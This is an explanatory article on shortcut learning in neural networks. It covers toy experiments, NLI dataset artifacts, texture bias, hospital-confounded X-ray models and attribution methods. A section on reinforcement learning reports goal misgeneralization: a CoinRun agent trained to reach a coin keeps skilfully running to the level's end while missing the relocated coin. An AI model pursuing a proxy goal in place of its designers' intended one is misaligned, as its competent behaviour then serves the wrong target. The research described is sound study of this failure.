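# Shortcut learning: how neural networks solve tasks with heuristics instead of the intended abstractions

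## What is a shortcut, and how does it differ from the intended solution?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems, especially artificial neural networks, to solve a task using a cue that merely accompanied the right answer in the training examples. Such a system does well on ordinary tests but fails when the cue is missing or misleading. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. Researchers had described failures like this under several names before Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped them under one name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They call the mapping from inputs to outputs that a trained network implements its decision rule. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change in ways under which the intended solution,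 the rule the designers wanted, would still work.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple experiment. They generated 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half containing a single star and half a single moon. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned to label all 4,000 correctly and also did well on new images with the same layout. The researchers then made 2,000 images in which either shape could appear anywhere. Accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because the network had learned to use the shape's location and had learned almost nothing about the shape itself.

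A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum (in this network, after replacing any negative sum with zero). This network had three layers of 1,024 units between the pixels and two output units, one for "star" and one for "moon". It was "fully connected", meaning that every unit took input from the whole layer before it, and it had more than 40 million weights. Each image produces a pattern of activity in the intermediate layers. This pattern is the network's representation of the image, and the outputs depend on the image only through it.

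The weights start out random. Training then compares the network's answers with the correct labels by means of a loss function, a single number that measures how wrong the answers are. The star-and-moon network used the standard loss for classification, cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_i$ for one of the $N$ training images, $y_i$ for its correct label, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability that the network assigns to that label. The loss approaches zero as this probability approaches 1 for every training image. At each step, gradient descent computes which way a small change in each weight would reduce the loss, then moves all the weights a little in that direction: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice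 each step uses only a small batch of examples, which is why the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent. The star-and-moon network was trained with Adam, a common variant, using batches of 100 and five passes through the data, for a total of 200 steps.

That formula does not include shape, so a rule based on corners and a rule based on outline can bring the loss equally low on these 4,000 images. But the architecture can still make a network favor one rule. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account by three of the same researchers, therefore goes a little too far in concluding that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer one over the other. Their own experiment shows this, because they also trained a convolutional network with the same data and loss. It slides the same small filters across the whole canvas and, in this case, averages their responses over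 all positions before giving an answer. The averaging discards most of the information about where a shape was, and this network scored 100% on both the training images and shapes in random positions. Everything besides the data that makes a learner prefer one fitting solution to another is called inductive bias.

The experiment also includes two kinds of test that are central to the study of shortcuts. New images with the old layout make up an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, meaning that the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Developers usually get one by setting aside a random part of their data before training. Images with shapes in random positions make up an o.o.d. ("out of distribution") test, because they differ systematically from the training images. The corner rule and the shape rule give the same answer on every i.i.d.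 image, so no i.i.d. test, however large, can show which rule the network learned.

### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The next contains the rules that fit the training data, and the one inside that contains the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. Shortcuts are in this third set but fail on o.o.d. tests, unlike the intended solution at the centre. In the paper's toy problem, counting white pixels is another rule that fits the training images, because the moons are smaller than the stars.

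| Decision rule | Training images | New images, same layout | New images, any position | New images, any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | half right | half right | half right | half right |
| Look the image up in a memorised list | all right | guesswork | guesswork | guesswork |
| Go by the corner | all right | all right | half right | all right |
| Count white pixels | all right | all right | all right | unreliable |
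| Go by the shape | all right | all right | all right | all right |

The memorised list and the corner rule both fit the training data perfectly, but they fail later for different reasons. A network that memorises is overfitting, because it relies on accidents of the particular images it was trained on. Those accidents do not recur in a fresh sample, so an ordinary i.i.d. test reveals the problem, and more data from the same source tends to fix it. The corner rule relies on a regularity that holds throughout the distribution, so a million more images with the same layout would only confirm it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore warn that opportunities for shortcuts do not go away simply because a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude.

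Real networks need not fall into just one region. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that a very large network may follow a shortcut on most training examples and memorise the ones where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. It then gets every training example right without having learned the intended rule.

As the table shows, pixel counting still works when positions change. The convolutional network's 100% score on the randomised images therefore rules out the corner rule but leaves open whether the network used shape or size. Averaging over positions makes a count rather easy to compute. An o.o.d. test exposes only the shortcuts that its particular change breaks.

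### Generalising in the wrong direction

The network may have scored 51% by following the corner rule rather than by guessing. When shapes can land anywhere, about half the stars still land in the usual star corners and half the moons in the usual moon corners, so a network that always followed the rule would score about 50%. If the researchers had instead swapped the star and moon corners, a network following the rule would have scored close to zero, while one that was guessing would still have scored about 50%.

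A network that has learned a shortcut still generalises, in that it applies its rule quite consistently to images it has never seen, but the rule is the wrong one. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of standard image classifiers of the time, which labelled certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty, though the patterns shared perhaps a curve or some parallel lines with a real guitar. Such a network puts an enormous set of images in the guitar class, and many of them look to people like noise, or like aeroplanes, cats and food. Yet rotating an image of a real object or adding a little noise, which no person would think relevant, can change the network's answer. They see this as a failure "to generalise in the intended direction".

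A decision rule that uses some features of the input ignores others. This is often desirable, since a classifier should ignore where an object stands in the frame. The corner rule ignores shape instead. It works under new conditions only to the extent that the features it uses still predict the label.

### Horses, rats and students

Psychologists met this problem long before there were networks to train. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered questions by tapping a hoof and seemed able to count, read and do sums. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, reports the experiments that settled the matter. He showed the horse number cards, sometimes in such a way that the questioner could not see them. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the answer and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, he was right 89%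 of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The cue turned out to be a slight movement of the head. Questioners bent forward a little after putting a question and jerked the head up, without meaning to, when the taps reached the right number. (Retellings, that of Steinmann and colleagues among them, often speak of facial expressions.)

Hans's case closely parallels the stars and moons. As long as the questioner knew the answer, doing arithmetic and watching the questioner's head led to the same taps, so more questions of that kind could not have shown which one Hans was doing. Distinguishing them required a change in conditions that reliably removed the visual cue. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not decide whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those right. His owner, von Osten, had counted such trials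 as ones in which Hans saw nothing, which made it look as though the horse needed no visual cue.

Geirhos and colleagues add a story about rats that ran a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be telling subtle shades of colour apart. The apparent ability was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, and it vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story rests on one researcher's recollection from the early 1990s, not on a published experiment. The evidence for the tank story is weaker still. In it, a military system for spotting tanks in photographs learned the weather instead, because the pictures with and without tanks came from different days. Machine-learning courses have long used the story as a warning, and *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) introduces it as a legend.

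Shortcut learning has a counterpart in education called "surface learning", the habit of memorising material for an exam without trying to understand it. Marton and Säljö, in *Approaches to Learning*, describe an experiment in which students read a newspaper article on university reform and then explained what it had argued. The students who missed the point had been trying to remember the words instead of looking for the argument. Whether this lowers a student's marks depends on the test. Scouller (1998), in *The influence of assessment method on students' learning approaches*, surveyed 206 education students who sat a multiple-choice exam and wrote an essay for the same course. Students who reported surface strategies tended to write poorer essays, while those who reported deep strategies tended to do worse on the multiple-choice exam. These are correlations based on students' own reports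 of how they studied, so they show only that a narrow test can fail to reward understanding.

### Who decides what was intended?

Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on which rule was intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder". Suppose someone wanted a detector for the two pairs of corners and had only these 4,000 images to train it on. The images and labels would be the same, except for the labels' names. The fully connected network would then have learned the intended solution, and the convolutional network, which scored perfectly on shapes in random positions, would have taken a shortcut.

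Steinmann and colleagues include this dependence in a formal definition. They call a correlation between a feature and the label spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. A spurious correlation therefore depends on the data and the task, while a shortcut is a property of a model. Their running example is a set of bird photographs labeled "landbird" or "waterbird". The labels don't specify whether the developer wants to classify birds by their own characteristics or by habitat. If the aim is to use the bird's own characteristics, the water behind it is spurious, but if the aim is to classify by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's appearance is spurious.

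Several researchers have tried to define shortcuts without referring to intention. One natural criterion is causation, under which a cue is bad if it does not cause the label. But Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give a simple example of a useful non-causal cue. The phase of the moon governs both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tides fairly well, and will continue to, even though it does not cause them.

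*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a statistical test instead. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part must add information about the answer beyond what the core part provides during training, but not once the system is in use. Shortcut learning is then reliance on the spurious part. This definition is precise and suits problems where the core feature predicts the answer imperfectly. But it excludes the textbook example of the stars and moons, where shape fully determines the label and location therefore adds no information even in training. The definition also still depends on intention, because someone has to specify the conditions in which the system will be used.

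Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, and propose one that compares two features on pairs of inputs where they conflict. In the toy problem, two stars belong in the same class, but the corner rule separates them if one is in a star corner and the other is in a moon corner. A star and a moon belong in different classes, but the corner rule groups them together if both are in star corners. The measure of shortcut bias combines these two kinds of error on a scale from 0 to 1, where a pure shape rule scores 0 and a pure corner rule scores 1. This captures the example well, but by one of their theorems, if a core feature exists, any model with accuracy above zero but below perfect has a shortcut feature in this sense. That stretches the word to cover nearly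 every error, including those that come from memorising. The calculation also needs the correct label for every input, including the conflicting pairs, and people have to supply the label for a star in a moon corner because the training set has no such image.

In practice, researchers use whatever criterion fits their purpose. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and recorded the reasons given for calling a correlation bad, sometimes more than one per paper. The reason was that the correlation would not generalise in 126 papers, that it was irrelevant to the task in 104, that it was harmful in 80, and that a human would not use it in 53. Only 12 papers used the ordinary statistical meaning of "spurious", which is that the correlation is not causal.

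These criteria can disagree. A cue that no doctor would think of may hold up in every hospital, and a stereotype may be statistically stable but still unacceptable in a hiring tool. Even the most popular criterion, that a rule should generalise, is incomplete, because for any correlation one can construct data in which it fails. Anyone who applies this criterion must therefore choose which changes in the data the rule should survive, and people usually leave that choice unstated. Designers usually cannot solve this problem by writing down the intended rule. Nobody knows how to state in full the rule for tasks such as recognising a cow or following an argument, which is why designers turned to learning from examples.

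## How are shortcuts exposed, and which ones have been found?

Designers usually cannot write down the intended rule, so they cannot check a trained network against it directly. Researchers instead guess a shortcut that would work on the training data, then construct inputs on which the shortcut and the intended solution give different answers. To interpret the results, Geirhos and colleagues adapt a principle from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. In their version, researchers should not credit a model with an ability such as reasoning if a shortcut explains its score equally well.

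### Hiding part of the input

The easiest way to expose a shortcut is to remove information the task should require and see whether a model still succeeds. This requires no new data. Much of the early work of this kind was on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers produced the largest datasets. For SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 550,000 pairs, workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label.

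In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should give little clue to the labels without the premises. It still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied premises, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

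The clues came from the crowd workers' habits. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping. For a neutral hypothesis, they tended to add a reason or purpose, which made it longer. For a hypothesis that the caption implied, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their worked example described two dogs running through a field as animals outdoors. The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

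Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a network that saw only the hypothesis, not the premise, on ten datasets. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. Its accuracy was 69.0% on SNLI, one of the six. On another, which other researchers had generated automatically from linguistic annotations, it reached 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. It did no better than guessing the most common label on the other four, so the weakness is not inherent in the task.

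A high score with half the input missing shows that a dataset offers a shortcut, but a model that sees both sentences may not use it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model relied partly on clues in the hypothesis. But it must also have learned something about how the two sentences relate, because a model that made the same predictions as the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored zero on the hard examples.

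Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on data written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on the other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share patterns of their own. SNLI is still in use, and its clues are still easy to find. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a simple classifier that used little more than single words and negations predicted with over 78% accuracy which hypotheses would make a hypothesis-only model highly confident.

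### Breaking the correlation

Hiding the premise cannot reveal a shortcut that uses both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models predicted entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This rule usually works in MultiNLI's training data, where they counted 2,158 examples that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. They therefore built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, in which the rule gives the right answer for only half the pairs.

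HANS covers three versions of the rule. The experiment mainly tested BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set.

| A premise implies any hypothesis that is… | Example where this fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
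| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| a complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

HANS has only two labels, so guessing would score 50%. BERT's far lower scores in the last column therefore suggest that it was following the rules. Three older models scored even lower, at 1% to 11% where the rules fail. BERT did not always follow the rules, however. It got 39% right on one type of sentence with "and", compared with 0% when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and the object.

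McCoy and colleagues tested whether the sentences were simply too hard. Crowd workers scored 76% overall and did about equally well on both kinds of example, while three people trained in linguistics averaged 97%. The researchers also tested whether BERT was unable to represent the necessary grammar. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT scored close to 100% on every part of HANS.

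Even that success came partly from new shortcuts. Some passive sentences in HANS imply their hypothesis and others do not. When the researchers left either kind out of the added examples, BERT scored 0% on that kind. It had apparently learned to give all passives the same answer.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, removed the cues' predictive value instead of reversing it. Their task gives a claim, a reason and two "warrants", or background assumptions, and asks which warrant makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people.

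Niven and Kao then measured how useful single words were as cues. For a word $k$, let $\alpha_k$ be the number of examples in which it appears in exactly one of the two warrants. Its coverage is $\xi_k = \alpha_k/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, and its productivity $\pi_k$ is the fraction of those $\alpha_k$ examples in which the warrant containing it is the right one. Someone who chose the warrant with the word in it, and tossed a coin in all other cases, could expect an accuracy of

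$$\xi_k\,\pi_k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\xi_k).$$

The strongest cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% over the whole dataset, which gives an accuracy of 57%. This cue has become the best-known detail of the study, but it cannot explain BERT's score, because its productivity on the test examples was only 52%, so choosing by "not" would have scored about 52% there. BERT must have combined many weaker cues, as Niven and Kao suggest. Its best run still reached 71% when it was given only the warrants, without the claim or the reason.

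For the decisive test, Niven and Kao added a copy of each test example with the claim negated. This makes the other warrant correct, so every warrant is right once and wrong once, and no word in it can predict the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The balanced test supports this much better than their other calculation, which adds up small gains between the best of 20 runs to account for the full 77%. But they tested a 2018 model trained on 1,210 arguments, so the result is weak evidence about what later models can do.

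Researchers have used the same approach on images and puzzles as well as sentence pairs. The Waterbirds dataset, for example, places birds on unusual backgrounds, and Melanie Mitchell's group varies familiar puzzles in ConceptARC and in letter-string analogies.

### Setting two cues against each other

Sometimes both cues are useful, and the question is which one a network relies on more. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many researchers believed that these networks recognised objects by their shape. The networks did badly on silhouettes and line drawings, which have no texture, but perhaps only because such images look so unlike photographs.

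The researchers therefore used an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface texture of another. They produced 1,280 images in which shape and texture pointed to different categories, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 17.2% to 42.9% for three other networks.

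These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. The percentages also measure how much a network relies on one cue relative to the other, so a network that chooses texture four times out of five may still be able to use shape when texture gives no clear answer.

A hidden-input test on the same photographs supports the same conclusion. The network received only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they were arranged. The right label was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Recognising objects in ImageNet thus requires surprisingly little information about their overall shape.

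The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch network's score dropped to 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images scored 79.0%, and it classified the conflict images by shape in 81% of cases. The architecture could therefore use shape, but it hadn't needed to for the original photographs.

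Texture is a less clear-cut shortcut than the grass around a cow, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. In their later survey, Geirhos and colleagues argue that the error is treating texture as if it alone defined the object.

### Moving to another hospital

Medical researchers can often run a natural o.o.d. test by trying a network on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance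 and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%), so ranking patients by hospital alone would have achieved an AUC of 0.861. A network can easily identify the hospital from an X-ray. One that the researchers trained to do this was correct for over 99.9% of the X-rays from both places. A metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark left or right was a strong clue, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

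The pneumonia network seems to have learned more about pneumonia than Geirhos and colleagues suggest. Recognizing the hospital inflated its score on the combined data from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but this shortcut can't help when all the X-rays come from one hospital. On each hospital separately, the network's AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Its AUC was 0.815 in Indiana, so it detected pneumonia about as well there as within the hospitals it was trained on. The Indiana figure is uncertain, however, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

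A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the shortcut affected what the network learned. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
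|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the diagnosis was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did equally well on their data and on data from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored on data from the training hospitals and, generally, the lower it scored on data from Indiana. The margins of error for the Indiana results overlap, so the size of that drop is less certain than the inflation of the scores at the training hospitals.

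Early systems for detecting COVID-19 could use an even stronger shortcut, because developers often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this arrangement with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks reached an average AUC of 0.992 on new X-rays from these sources but 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data, where positives and negatives came from the same region, generalized no better, with an AUC of 0.995 on Spanish X-rays and 0.70 on the first dataset.

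A drop like this can have causes other than shortcuts, such as hospitals applying a diagnosis differently. DeGrave and colleagues tested for that by counting as positive only the Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained.

Doing well at a new hospital does not rule out a shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a network can infer a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital, so if COVID-19 were more common in one sex everywhere, this cue would still work at the new hospital. Zech and colleagues note that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. It could then pass tests at many hospitals but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Similarly, Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, found that their skin cancer network was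 more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, which dermatologists tend to use on lesions that worry them.

Some researchers now look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses classifiers that detect a single image property, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate COVID-19 cases from the rest, the property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. One of these three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive X-rays for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset. A dataset can therefore pass this check and still create a shortcut when combined with negatives from elsewhere. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*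 (2025) presents a free tool that automatically screens large collections and flags images for human review. The paper warns that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19.

### Changing an agent's surroundings

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, by rewarding it for good outcomes. Here a shortcut is behavior that earned reward during training for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They then tested the agents, without further training, on altered versions of the game, including one with the paddle slightly higher. A person would adjust at once, but an agent trained with A3C, a standard method of the time, played much worse. It had evidently learned responses tied to the original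 layout instead of a general way to hit the ball. The researchers used the comparison to promote their own method, which models objects and causes and transferred better.

An agent that stays skilful but pursues the wrong target is more troubling than one that loses its skill, as the Breakout agent did. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) demonstrated this failure in CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs through a level while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it often missed the coin on the way.

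During training, getting the coin and getting to the end earned exactly the same reward. Moving the coin shows that the agent was not reliably pursuing it. The test can't distinguish whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, because both still lead to the same behavior.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result. It also found that a small change in training prevented the failure. When the coin appeared at random places in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent later collected coins placed anywhere.

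Di Langosco and colleagues also tested color against shape in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It generally chose the gem. This was a mistake only if the designers wanted it to look for lines rather than yellow things.

### Looking for what drives the output

All the tests so far require someone to suspect a particular cue. Attribution methods can suggest cues that nobody had thought of, by estimating how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For an image, the result is a heatmap, also called a saliency map. The method that DeGrave and colleagues used for their COVID-19 networks gives pixel $i$ of an image $x$ the value

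$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $f$ is the network's output and $x'$ is a comparison image from a set $D$, in this case the training X-rays without COVID-19. The method blends the comparison image into $x$, with $\alpha$ setting the proportions, and calculates how strongly the output responds to pixel $i$ in the blend. It multiplies this response by the difference between the two images at that pixel, then averages the results over many comparison images and values of $\alpha$.

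The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where doctors would look, but also the edges of the image, arrows drawn on the X-rays, and the markers for left and right. Since a heatmap only estimates what influenced the network, DeGrave and colleagues checked it by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. On the negative one, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost one half. On the positive one, it fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so the image still contained plenty of other evidence for the network to use, medical or not. Swapping random patches of the same size generally had much less effect.

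Looking through heatmaps one by one is slow, and a rare shortcut is easy to miss. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used a computer to group similar heatmaps. They applied this method to an older type of image classifier, not a neural network, that recognised horses well. One group of heatmaps highlighted a bottom corner of the picture, where many of the horse photographs carried their source archive's tag. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised these horses. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

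Heatmaps are ideal for detecting a tag in the corner, because it is small and obviously irrelevant. But a heatmap shows only where the evidence lies, not what it is. In the pneumonia study, most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, possibly through subtle effects of image processing or compression. A network that used those effects could produce a heatmap centred on the lungs and appear to be examining them. Researchers use probes of a network's internal activity to try to establish what information it has extracted, rather than where in the image it found it.

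### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are inputs with tiny changes, usually invisible to people, designed to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often alter patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs.

In their main experiment, the researchers altered ordinary labelled photographs imperceptibly so that a trained network would assign each one to a different, randomly chosen class, and then relabelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled throughout, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs. Yet a new network trained only on these images did far better than chance on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. Because the new labels were chosen at random, the visible objects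 could not have taught the network anything useful. It must have learned from the invisible patterns introduced by the alterations, and these patterns must also occur in normal photographs of each class.

The features altered in adversarial examples are hard to classify under any definition of a shortcut. They predict labels well on i.i.d. tests, and may do so on photographs from a new source as well. They fail when somebody deliberately alters them, even though the picture still looks the same to a person. A network that relies on them is therefore taking a shortcut if its designers wanted it to withstand such changes, but perhaps not if they only wanted accurate labels for ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues consider this reliance a shortcut, and attribute adversarial examples at least partly to shortcut learning.

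The same uncertainty arises in medicine, where people may want a network to notice what doctors cannot. A faint pattern in an X-ray could be an early sign of disease or an artifact of a particular scanner, and a heatmap would look the same either way. To tell them apart, researchers need X-rays of sick and healthy patients taken on the same scanner.

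## How can many different solutions all fit the training data perfectly?

Shortcuts are possible because training data usually don't determine how a network should treat inputs unlike those it has seen. Suppose every picture shows a star or a moon, in red or blue, on the left or the right, which makes eight possible pictures. The network is trained only on red stars on the left, labeled "star", and blue moons on the right, labeled "moon".

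A decision rule gives one of two answers for each of the eight pictures, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The training data determine the answers for two pictures and leave the other six free, so $2^6 = 64$ rules fit the data perfectly. The table compares three of these 64 rules on the unseen pictures. The intended solution is to classify the pictures by shape.

| Unseen picture | Go by shape | Go by colour | Go by the majority of the three features |
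|---|---|---|---|
| Red star, right | star | star | star |
| Blue star, left | star | moon | star |
| Blue star, right | star | moon | moon |
| Red moon, left | moon | star | star |
| Red moon, right | moon | star | moon |
| Blue moon, left | moon | moon | moon |

The colour rule agrees with the shape rule on two of the six unseen pictures, and the majority vote agrees with it on four. Of all 64 rules, $\binom{6}{k}$ agree with the shape rule on exactly $k$ unseen pictures. One rule agrees on all six, 20 agree on three, and one gets every unseen picture wrong. For any unseen picture, 32 rules output "star" and 32 output "moon", so the training data alone give no reason to prefer either label.

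More pictures of the same two kinds would not rule out any of the 64 rules. One picture of a new kind cuts the number to 32, though some pictures are more useful than others. A blue star on the left rules out the colour rule but not the majority vote, while a blue star on the right rules out both. Singling out the shape rule would take all six unseen pictures, with their labels. The number of rules that fit grows very fast with the number of features. With ten features instead of three, it would be $2^{1022}$, which has 308 digits.

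### Fitting random labels

This count assumes that the learner could end up with any of the 64 rules, but a real network might be too limited for that. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how limited networks are by giving them labels with no pattern. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one, then trained ordinary networks with the same settings as for the original labels.

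| Network | Labels | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (a small Inception) | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Convolutional (a small Inception) | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | random | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, and training took at most a few times longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories, even though its settings weren't adjusted.

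Zhang and colleagues also prove that even a very simple network can fit any labels whatsoever. For $n$ different inputs of $d$ numbers each, it needs one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights:

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a\cdot x - b_j,\, 0).$$

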